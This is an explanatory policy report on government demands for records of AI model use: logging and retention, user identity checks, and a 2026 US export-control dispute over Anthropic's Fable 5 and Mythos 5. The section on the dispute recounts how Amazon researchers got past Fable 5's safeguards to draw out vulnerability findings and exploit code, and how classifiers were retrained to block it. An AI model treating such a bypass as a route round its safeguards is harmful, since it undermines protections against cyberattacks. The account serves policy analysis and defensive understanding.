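# What governments can require AI companies to record and disclose about the use of their models

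## What do governments want to know about the use of an AI model?

Most people who use a large AI model send their requests over the internet to a data centre where the model runs. Every company along the way can record something about who sent the request, from where and for what purpose. Governments have begun to demand some of these records, and in a few cases they have also decided who may send requests.

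Earlier rules mainly covered how companies make models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these two thresholds with British plans and finds that none of the three addresses inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. This omission has become harder to defend because much of what a model can do now depends on how long people let it work on a problem and which tools they connect to it.

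### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital pharmacist in Lyon is revising the hospital's stock of antidotes and asks a medical reference app how a certain nerve agent acts on the body. The app maker has her name and work email from the login, her employer from the hospital's subscription contract, and her rough location from her IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). It also has her question, alongside everything else she has asked that month.

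The app maker has no model of its own. Its server adds some instructions to her question and sends both through an API, the interface through which another company's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The request comes from the app maker's server and account, so the company that runs the model sees a software firm, perhaps in Dublin, but not the pharmacist. App makers can help that company distinguish between users a little better. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but doesn't require, that they attach a "safety identifier", a code computed from the user's username or email address. With it, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, can see which requests come from the same person without learning who that is. The API of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar optional field, and its instructions tell app makers to leave out names, email addresses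 and phone numbers.

If the app maker buys directly from the AI company, the question goes to that company next. The company may first run it through a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that assesses whether a request or answer is dangerous and can block it. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a request that fails such a check stops before any of the answer appears. Otherwise the model produces the answer, and the company sends it to the app maker with a count of tokens, the word fragments by which it measures and bills use. Ansari found this kind of metering at all four providers in the study: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

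If the app maker instead rents the model from a cloud company, the AI company may know almost nothing about how it is used. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the model maker's software into accounts that the model maker cannot enter, so the model maker has no access to logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic's model could answer the pharmacist without anyone at Anthropic being able to find out that she had asked. But AWS may hold the whole exchange. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS's *Data retention* adds that AWS does not pass the content to Anthropic.

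App makers, cloud companies and resellers are intermediaries between the AI company and the person using the model. Each can remove, often for good reasons, a detail that the next company would need to answer a government's question.

Two other routes involve no intermediaries. If the pharmacist had used an AI company's own chat app, that company would have held all the information itself. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed a consumer's name, email address, phone number, payment details, prompts, and a location derived from the IP address. If the hospital had downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, the request would have stayed inside the hospital. No outside company would have a record for a government to demand.

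### Content and metadata

A log is a stored record of a request and what followed. It may hold content, meaning the prompts, the answers and any actions the model took, or only metadata, such as the account, the time, the model and the volume of use. The time a company keeps a log before deleting it is called the retention period. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Some business customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company does not store their prompts and answers after responding. Records of administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, continue as before under ZDR, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*.

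The line between content and metadata is also blurry. OpenAI counts a classifier's label for a prompt as metadata derived from content. A record that the pharmacist's account triggered a chemical-weapons warning at 10.14 on a Tuesday contains none of her words, but it could harm her more than most of what she typed that day.

### The demands

Governments want to know several separate things about the use of an AI model, and different companies on the path from model to user hold the information. Public debate tends to group these demands together as "oversight" or "monitoring".

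1. Who has access? A state may want the name of a person, of an organisation, or only of the account holder. Banks have long had a duty of this kind, the know-your-customer check (KYC): they must establish who a customer is before serving them and then watch for signs of misuse. Early proposals for AI aimed KYC at the few large customers who rent computers for long training runs. Requests to a finished model, as Ansari points out, are far more numerous, and software generates many of them.

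2. Under which jurisdiction? The pharmacist's nationality, her location, the app maker's seat, the data centre and the stored log may point to five different countries. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region for storing content, but the choice does not cover account data and usage statistics. Providers' regional records have a limit of their own, in Ansari's account: they show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, and do not prove which machine ran the model.

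3. Which capabilities were used? The same model can draft a letter or look for a way into a power company's network, and states care about a short list of such abilities. A log shows text. Somebody, or some classifier, has to judge which ability the text drew on.

4. What did the model do? This question has grown with the spread of agents, models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or another program. An agent may change a file or submit a form on a machine that the AI company does not control. When it sends data to an outside tool server, OpenAI notes, the retention rules of that server's operator apply.

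5. For how long do access and records last? Permission to use a model can outlive the reason for granting it, and a company may delete a log before an investigator thinks of asking. There is a technical side to this as well. Some misuse becomes visible only when a company looks at several interactions together, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and a company that stores nothing has little to look back on.

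### What a state can order a company to do

Governments can impose different duties on companies to learn what they want to know. The duty that sounds lightest is to collect information. For example, China's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for AI-generated media, require real-name verification, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A second duty is to keep information the company already has. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the AI Act requires businesses that use an AI system the law classes as high-risk to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. The EU has since postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

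A duty to report requires a company to disclose information without being asked. The AI Act imposes this duty for serious incidents, partly because frontier companies know much more about their models than regulators do, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The definition of an incident can be broad. Under the FRONTIER Act, a US bill from July 2026, loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is harmed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

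When a company has a duty to hand over information, the authority chooses when to ask and what to ask about. The EU's AI Office, for example, may request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Finally, a state can order a company to refuse service. The United States did so in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend access to two models for "any foreign national". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulty of complying.

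Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the pharmacist's question. Under an order to collect information, she had to prove her name before asking the question, to a company she may never have heard of. An order to keep records adds no new fact about her, but her question stays on a server for months, where a thief could steal it or a court could demand it. If the company has to report only how many chemical-weapons warnings it recorded that month, the government gets a total that includes hers, but if it has to hand over the record, an official reads her question, perhaps next to her name.

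A company may refuse a user without anyone reading anything, but she still loses the tool. Her colleagues might lose it too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that where an app maker sends no identifiers for its users, suspicious cyber activity can lead to a suspension of the app maker's whole organisation. Refusing users by nationality also requires the company to learn the nationality of every user, including those it goes on to serve.

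### The reasons states give

Misuse in cyberattacks and biology comes up most often. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that, in late 2025, used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. In biology, the fear is that a model could help someone with little training make or obtain a dangerous pathogen. Records of use might reveal the attempt in time to stop it.

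Export controls are meant to keep strategic technology from rival states. For AI, until 2026, they covered chips and the files containing a model's parameters. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) regard the June order as the first time such controls have been enforced against access to a running model.

A related worry is that a competitor can copy a strong model by sending it a very large number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation. Each request may look harmless, so most of the evidence is metadata about the number of requests, their timing, and which accounts behave alike.

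Agents raise the problem of accountability because the person who set a task may be far removed from the action that caused the damage. When China's internet regulator introduced its policy on agents in May 2026, it named the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised operation and malfunction (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). Governments do not agree on the remedy. According to *AI Identity* (2026), they do not even agree on what problem rules about an agent's identity are meant to solve.

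The most familiar reason governments want records of AI use is to investigate crimes. A prompt can show what a suspect knew or planned, much as a search history can. US law already requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for that purpose even when a customer has zero data retention.

### Two conflicts

All of these demands face objections about customer privacy. People put medical questions, legal troubles and half-formed thoughts into prompts, so monitoring each request exposes them in a way that monitoring a training run did not. Most of the people whose data would be collected, like the pharmacist, are of no interest to any government.

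The other ground is commercial confidentiality, which protects the secrets of both business customers and AI companies. Business customers send financial records, unpublished research and plans for new products through these models. The security research firm Securosis wrote in June 2026 that regulated businesses and European organisations use Bedrock instead of going directly to the model's maker because of the promise that the maker would never see their data. AI companies' own secrets include who their customers are and how much each one uses, which would be valuable to rivals, and exactly what triggers a safety classifier, which would be useful to attackers.

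## What did the United States demand of AI companies in 2026?

Within about seven weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government asked AI companies for early access to their strongest models, barred foreigners from two of those models, and began to approve individual customers. Congress passed no new law for any of this.

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding unknown flaws in software and combining them into working attacks that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploited them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Glasswing began with 12 partners and later added about 40 more US software companies, in consultation with security agencies. Later that spring, Anthropic gave the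 government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Officials were therefore already reviewing customer lists before any order required them to. Relations worsened when Anthropic said it had added about 50 more names, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of what they can do in cyberattacks. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations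 that get access before, or instead of, the general public. Officials and the developer may also choose those partners together.

The order's text places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the government's period can start well before public release. Press accounts often describe it simply as a period before public release. An earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

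Companies can decline all of this. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. Under the order, the government asks a company for a model and, when partners are being chosen, for the names of prospective customers, but it asks for nothing about individual users. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, and the crisis came ten days into that period.

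### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's own timeline in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. (Some accounts, such as that of the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), date Mythos 5 to April, but the April model was an earlier preview.)

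Two days later Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, told the government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In Herrera and Nolan's account, the disclosure was almost accidental. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every company's leading models were a worry.

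On the morning of the next day, Friday 12 June, officials talked to Anthropic for hours, trying to get it to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government telephoned to say that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, and gave no details. Anthropic did not receive the written order until 5.21 p.m., although several law firms attach the 90-minute deadline to it. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

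Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order, an "is informed" letter. Such a letter allows the Commerce Department to impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately, without making a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Anthropic had no such licence, so the requirement was in effect a ban. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers disagree about whether answering someone's prompt is an export at all.

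The directive barred some of Anthropic's own engineers from using the model they worked on. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

### What the bypass let out

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

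Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts came to the same view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions normal defenders would ask. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed.

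A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Nobody disputed that the bypass worked, but Anthropic's tests found that it gave an attacker very little. Officials seem to have been more concerned with the model behind the safeguards, which by Anthropic's own description could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If one team got past the safeguards within days, another might get further. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of harmful abilities at once, though it also expected that somebody eventually would.

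The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details. Both could be partly right, since White House officials themselves said that Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the models.

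### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order, though Fable 5 remained unavailable. A new letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

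Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, which was odd because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and should have worried anyone afraid of cyberattacks more. But it had few enough users that an official could read a list of them.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

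Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.

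The commitment that matters most for records about users is to inform the government of malicious activity. It is one of three listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. The order of 12 June was about refusing service, but ending it left Anthropic with something close to a duty to report. The public does not know what counts as malicious activity, how soon Anthropic must report it, or whether a report names the customer. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

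### The government and the customer lists

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but only about 20 customers got access, and O'Brien reports that the administration had to approve each of them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not say that the government had to approve them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes customer-by-customer approval, as O'Brien does.

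OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees much the same, according to Quartz (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered the center's questions in Washington. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

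On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Their decisions would cover the partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar cybersecurity programme. That week the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws together with companies. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of approving access to the models. The June order had called for a clearinghouse too, but only to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

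A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that all meetings and tests are voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". On Glasswing and Daybreak, this unnamed official contradicts two unnamed sources. The denial is hard to accept for Mythos 5, since Lutnick had signed a letter three weeks earlier with a list of approved organisations attached. CNBC's claim that companies had made these decisions alone until then is also not quite right, given the list of 111 that Anthropic submitted in the spring.

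Foreign partners fared worst. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations and was still discussing Glasswing's international members with the government. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2 July 2026) reported that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies.

A voluntary framework meant to organize these demands was due at the start of August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished it early that month but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what was in it. Companies therefore entered the autumn knowing what had happened to Anthropic, while the text of the framework remained unavailable to the public.

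### Was it right to act so fast?

The best argument for what Lutnick did is that a jailbreak can spread across the internet in an afternoon, while an ordinary export rule takes months. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the letter before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on the government's own risk assessment, not on a phone call, and that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official also argued that the model had to stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems.

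Even critics such as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accept that a president may have to act against a dangerous model and that another administration might have done the same here. Anthropic itself holds that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that Congress has written into law.

But urgency can only justify delaying an explanation. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. A company building its next model would need the same answers to know whether a bypass like Amazon's would lead to a phone call or a shutdown.

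Anthropic has proposed a common scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. The Amazon bypass would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale might have eased tensions in June, although a government would be unwise to rely on a scale that only the companies had written.

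The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls Anthropic "a disfavored firm" and notes that the government put no similar controls on GPT-5.5, where the same technique works. In February the administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

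Neither case was about the Commerce letter, and they show at most that a motive existed. Officials had another explanation, that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later also count against the idea that only Anthropic had anything to fear. But OpenAI got a request and a phased launch, while Anthropic got a letter threatening criminal penalties.

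The charge of "de facto licensing" is the best supported. The letter did not technically break the executive order, because the order's promise not to create licences covers only its own section on frontier models and leaves the Commerce Department's other powers intact. But that promise offers little protection in practice if a company that declines the voluntary review can lose its product on a Friday evening. Kessler came close to saying this when he told the committee that if companies do not follow the path in the executive order, his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, was warning by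 the end of the month against restricting access to American models.

Secrecy makes such power easier to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that quietly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported this happening, but if it did, outsiders would have no list of trusted partners to check.

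### The customer who sued

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the judge to strike down the order, and announced that it would also seek an injunction (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The complaint describes the harm to the company as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

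According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion mainly argues that the order goes beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the law the letter was based on, allows. Legion also argues in its complaint that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

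The government withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled, and no decision in the case appears to have been reported since. An injunction would now have little to stop, so a judge could dismiss the case as moot. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the right to impose the controls again. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company its model back sooner than a lawsuit. That is sensible advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no court will decide whether the government was allowed to impose the controls.

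### Would more data have kept the models on?

Anthropic said it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. This supports an uncomfortable argument against collecting little data. If Anthropic had known who its users were, it could have blocked foreigners and kept serving Americans, which would have harmed fewer people.

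The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need controls based on users' nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it may collect information about citizenship and nationality.

The argument is correct only about Americans, who lost access solely because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Foreign users would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept better records. With those records, Anthropic would have identified the pharmacist in Lyon by name and still cut off her access to Fable 5.

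Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, asking for users' nationality on the sign-up form would not have been enough either. People can lie on a form, and they can hide their location with a cheap VPN. Anthropic would also have needed proof of immigration status, because the legal term "foreign person" excludes foreigners who are lawful residents of the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If someone reached the model through another company's app, that company would have had to collect the proof and pass it on. Legion, for example, is an American company with an American account, so a check on the account holder would have cleared it while its Canadian developers kept using the model.

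Mythos 5 is a better test, because Anthropic knew which organisations had access to it. Anthropic still cut them off, because it could know that a bank was American without knowing the nationalities of the bank's security staff. Two weeks later those organisations began to regain access, and no one had to collect proof of their employees' nationality, because Lutnick had changed the rule so that approval of an organisation also covered its foreign employees.

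Most of the damage came from the order's breadth. One of its two legal grounds concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign persons from every country, including Canada and France. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out on its own. An order limited to the military-intelligence countries would have affected far fewer customers, and a few days' notice would have given Anthropic time to separate at least some of its other customers from those covered.

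Anthropic could have spared its American users on 12 June only if it had collected proof of status from a very large number of people before anyone asked for it. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of users. The controls lasted eighteen days, but Anthropic could have kept those records for as long as it chose.

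## How can a company establish who its users are?

Most AI companies identify an ordinary user by an email address and perhaps a payment card. Neither proves the user's name, let alone their nationality, which determined who could use Fable 5 in June 2026. To learn more, a company has to run an identity check. OpenAI and Anthropic both outsource much of this work to Persona, a US firm that checks customers for many other businesses.

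### An identity check, step by step

Suppose the Dublin founder of the pharmacist's reference app wants a model that its maker reserves for verified customers. He first claims an identity by giving his own name and his company's legal name, address and registration number. An impostor could enter the same details, so the claim only gives the later steps something to test.

Next he photographs his passport. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires the physical document and does not accept scans, screenshots or digital IDs, presumably because they are easier to alter and pass around. Software looks for signs of tampering and compares the printed details with the coded lines at the foot of the page. Some checks also read the passport's chip, which carries the issuing state's digital signature and is very hard to forge. The company can then be fairly sure that Ireland issued the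 passport, but the person presenting it could have stolen it.

The live selfie is meant to catch people using a stolen passport. Software first looks for signs of a live face rather than a photo, a mask or a video fed into the phone's camera software. It then converts the selfie and the passport portrait into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software treats the faces as a match. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors, but also more honest people whose passport photos are several years old.

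The company then compares the name with watchlists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests the US list of sanctioned persons and the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US technology. Names are hard to match because the same Arabic or Chinese name has several spellings in Latin letters and thousands of people can share one, so somebody has to check the near matches by hand. The lists also won't include newly founded front companies.

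Verifying a business customer takes a further step. OpenAI can check an official register to confirm that the founder's firm exists, and may also ask for proof that he can act on its behalf. A thorough check also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the firm. The US definition that Egan and Heim adopt covers anyone who exercises substantial control or who holds at least 25%, directly or indirectly. If an investor owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the app maker, her indirect share is 30%, so she counts as a beneficial owner. If five cousins each hold 20%, none of them counts unless that cousin also exercises substantial control.

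Checking ownership has become harder in the United States since Egan and Heim wrote. They counted on a rule, due to start in January 2024, requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a shell company formed in Delaware no longer has to report its owners.

Checks also go out of date. Passports expire, people change jobs and investors sell firms, so banks repeat their checks, more often for customers they consider risky. Between checks, somebody may steal the founder's password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving an identity, which ties a real person to an account, from a secure login, which keeps other people out of it afterwards. OpenAI now requires individual members of its programme for cybersecurity work to log in with a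 hardware security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. Members who lose access because their account security lapsed have to prove their identity again.

### What the check proves

If the founder passes the identity check, the company knows that the document, face and account belong to the same person, but governments often want to know something else about him.

To enforce a rule of one account per person, for instance, a company needs proof that a new user has not registered before. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. Comparing passport numbers would be a simple way to enforce this, but a dual national could register once with each passport. Comparing faces is more reliable but far more intrusive, because the company has to keep every user's face data and search all of it whenever someone new registers. False matches also increase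 with the number of faces stored. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through ten million faces will produce about ten false matches for a person who has never registered.

Checking a user's age requires much less information than establishing their identity. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, a user whom Anthropic suspects of being under 18 can verify their age through Yoti, an outside firm, using a selfie from which software estimates age, a photo of an ID, or an existing digital ID. Yoti deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. Estimating age from a face works well for a man of forty but badly for a woman of nineteen, who will probably have to show a document.

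A passport proves one nationality but cannot rule out a second. A driving licence usually does not prove nationality, although OpenAI and Anthropic both accept it. Anthropic would also have needed residence papers to apply the June order.

Proof of employment has to come from the employer. A work email address shows only that someone controls a mailbox, and company registers list directors but not staff. OpenAI's cyber programme therefore requires customer organisations to keep an up-to-date list of approved users. The proof is out of date as soon as an employee leaves, and the AI company will not know unless the employer reports it.

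Documents cannot prove that a user's purpose is legitimate. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from an attacker who falsely claims to own it. A company can ask for a statement of purpose, a professional record or a contract that authorises the testing of a particular system, but it must then monitor what the customer does. Verifying a customer's identity does not show how they will use the model, and some of the people best placed to misuse a model work at legitimate security firms.

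### Rules for companies that rent out computers

Egan and Heim wrote their scheme for cloud companies that rent developers the computers they use to train models. They proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for customers whose total computing use passes a threshold, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of customers would have passed the threshold.

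A cloud company can measure how much computation a customer uses without reading anyone's data, because it already bills by the hour for each chip. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. The first would come after about two weeks, leaving another two to finish the check. A customer who reaches the threshold without passing the check loses access.

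The cloud company would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. For owners and key staff, it would also need aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. Customers would describe in general terms what they want the computers for. The cloud company would keep most of this information to itself and report a customer to the government only if the customer fitted a "high-risk" profile, for example because of strong links to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need. It would also keep records of the customers it refused.

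The scheme is sensible for its purpose. Anyone who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know who is paying. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, add that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after shipping it abroad.

A customer can avoid these checks by splitting a project among several suppliers so that each provides an amount below the threshold. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to compare customer records, possibly with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common, but competitors who exchange customer data may break antitrust law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates KYC for computing power as feasible in the near term, but also warns that a customer whom one provider has refused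 can spread the work across other providers or countries.

Egan and Heim excluded the use of finished models from their scheme, and extending it to cover that use would be hard. A dangerous answer can cost less than a cent, so no threshold based on how much someone uses a model separates the people worth checking from everyone else.

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that adopted part of this idea. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule would require US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, not just the largest. They would collect each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer connects. Each provider would certify its verification programme to the department every year and be responsible for its foreign resellers. Providers would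 also report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and would limit or close accounts that foreign attackers used.

Like the June order, the proposal would have made companies check everyone's nationality to find the foreigners, but it gave them time to prepare.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The duty to report training runs came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks come from an order that Trump himself signed in 2021, so the department could revive that half of the proposal. Even then, the rule would cover customers who rent computers, but not the founder in Dublin, who buys answers from a model through an API, let alone the pharmacist.

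Since 2022, India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, has required data centres, cloud companies and VPN sellers to record each customer's verified name, address and contact details, the IP addresses assigned to them, the dates and stated purpose of their use, and the ownership of business customers. Companies must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The rule does not mention companies that sell access to models. Several VPN companies, including NordVPN and ExpressVPN, removed their servers from India rather than comply, and ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian IP addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain.

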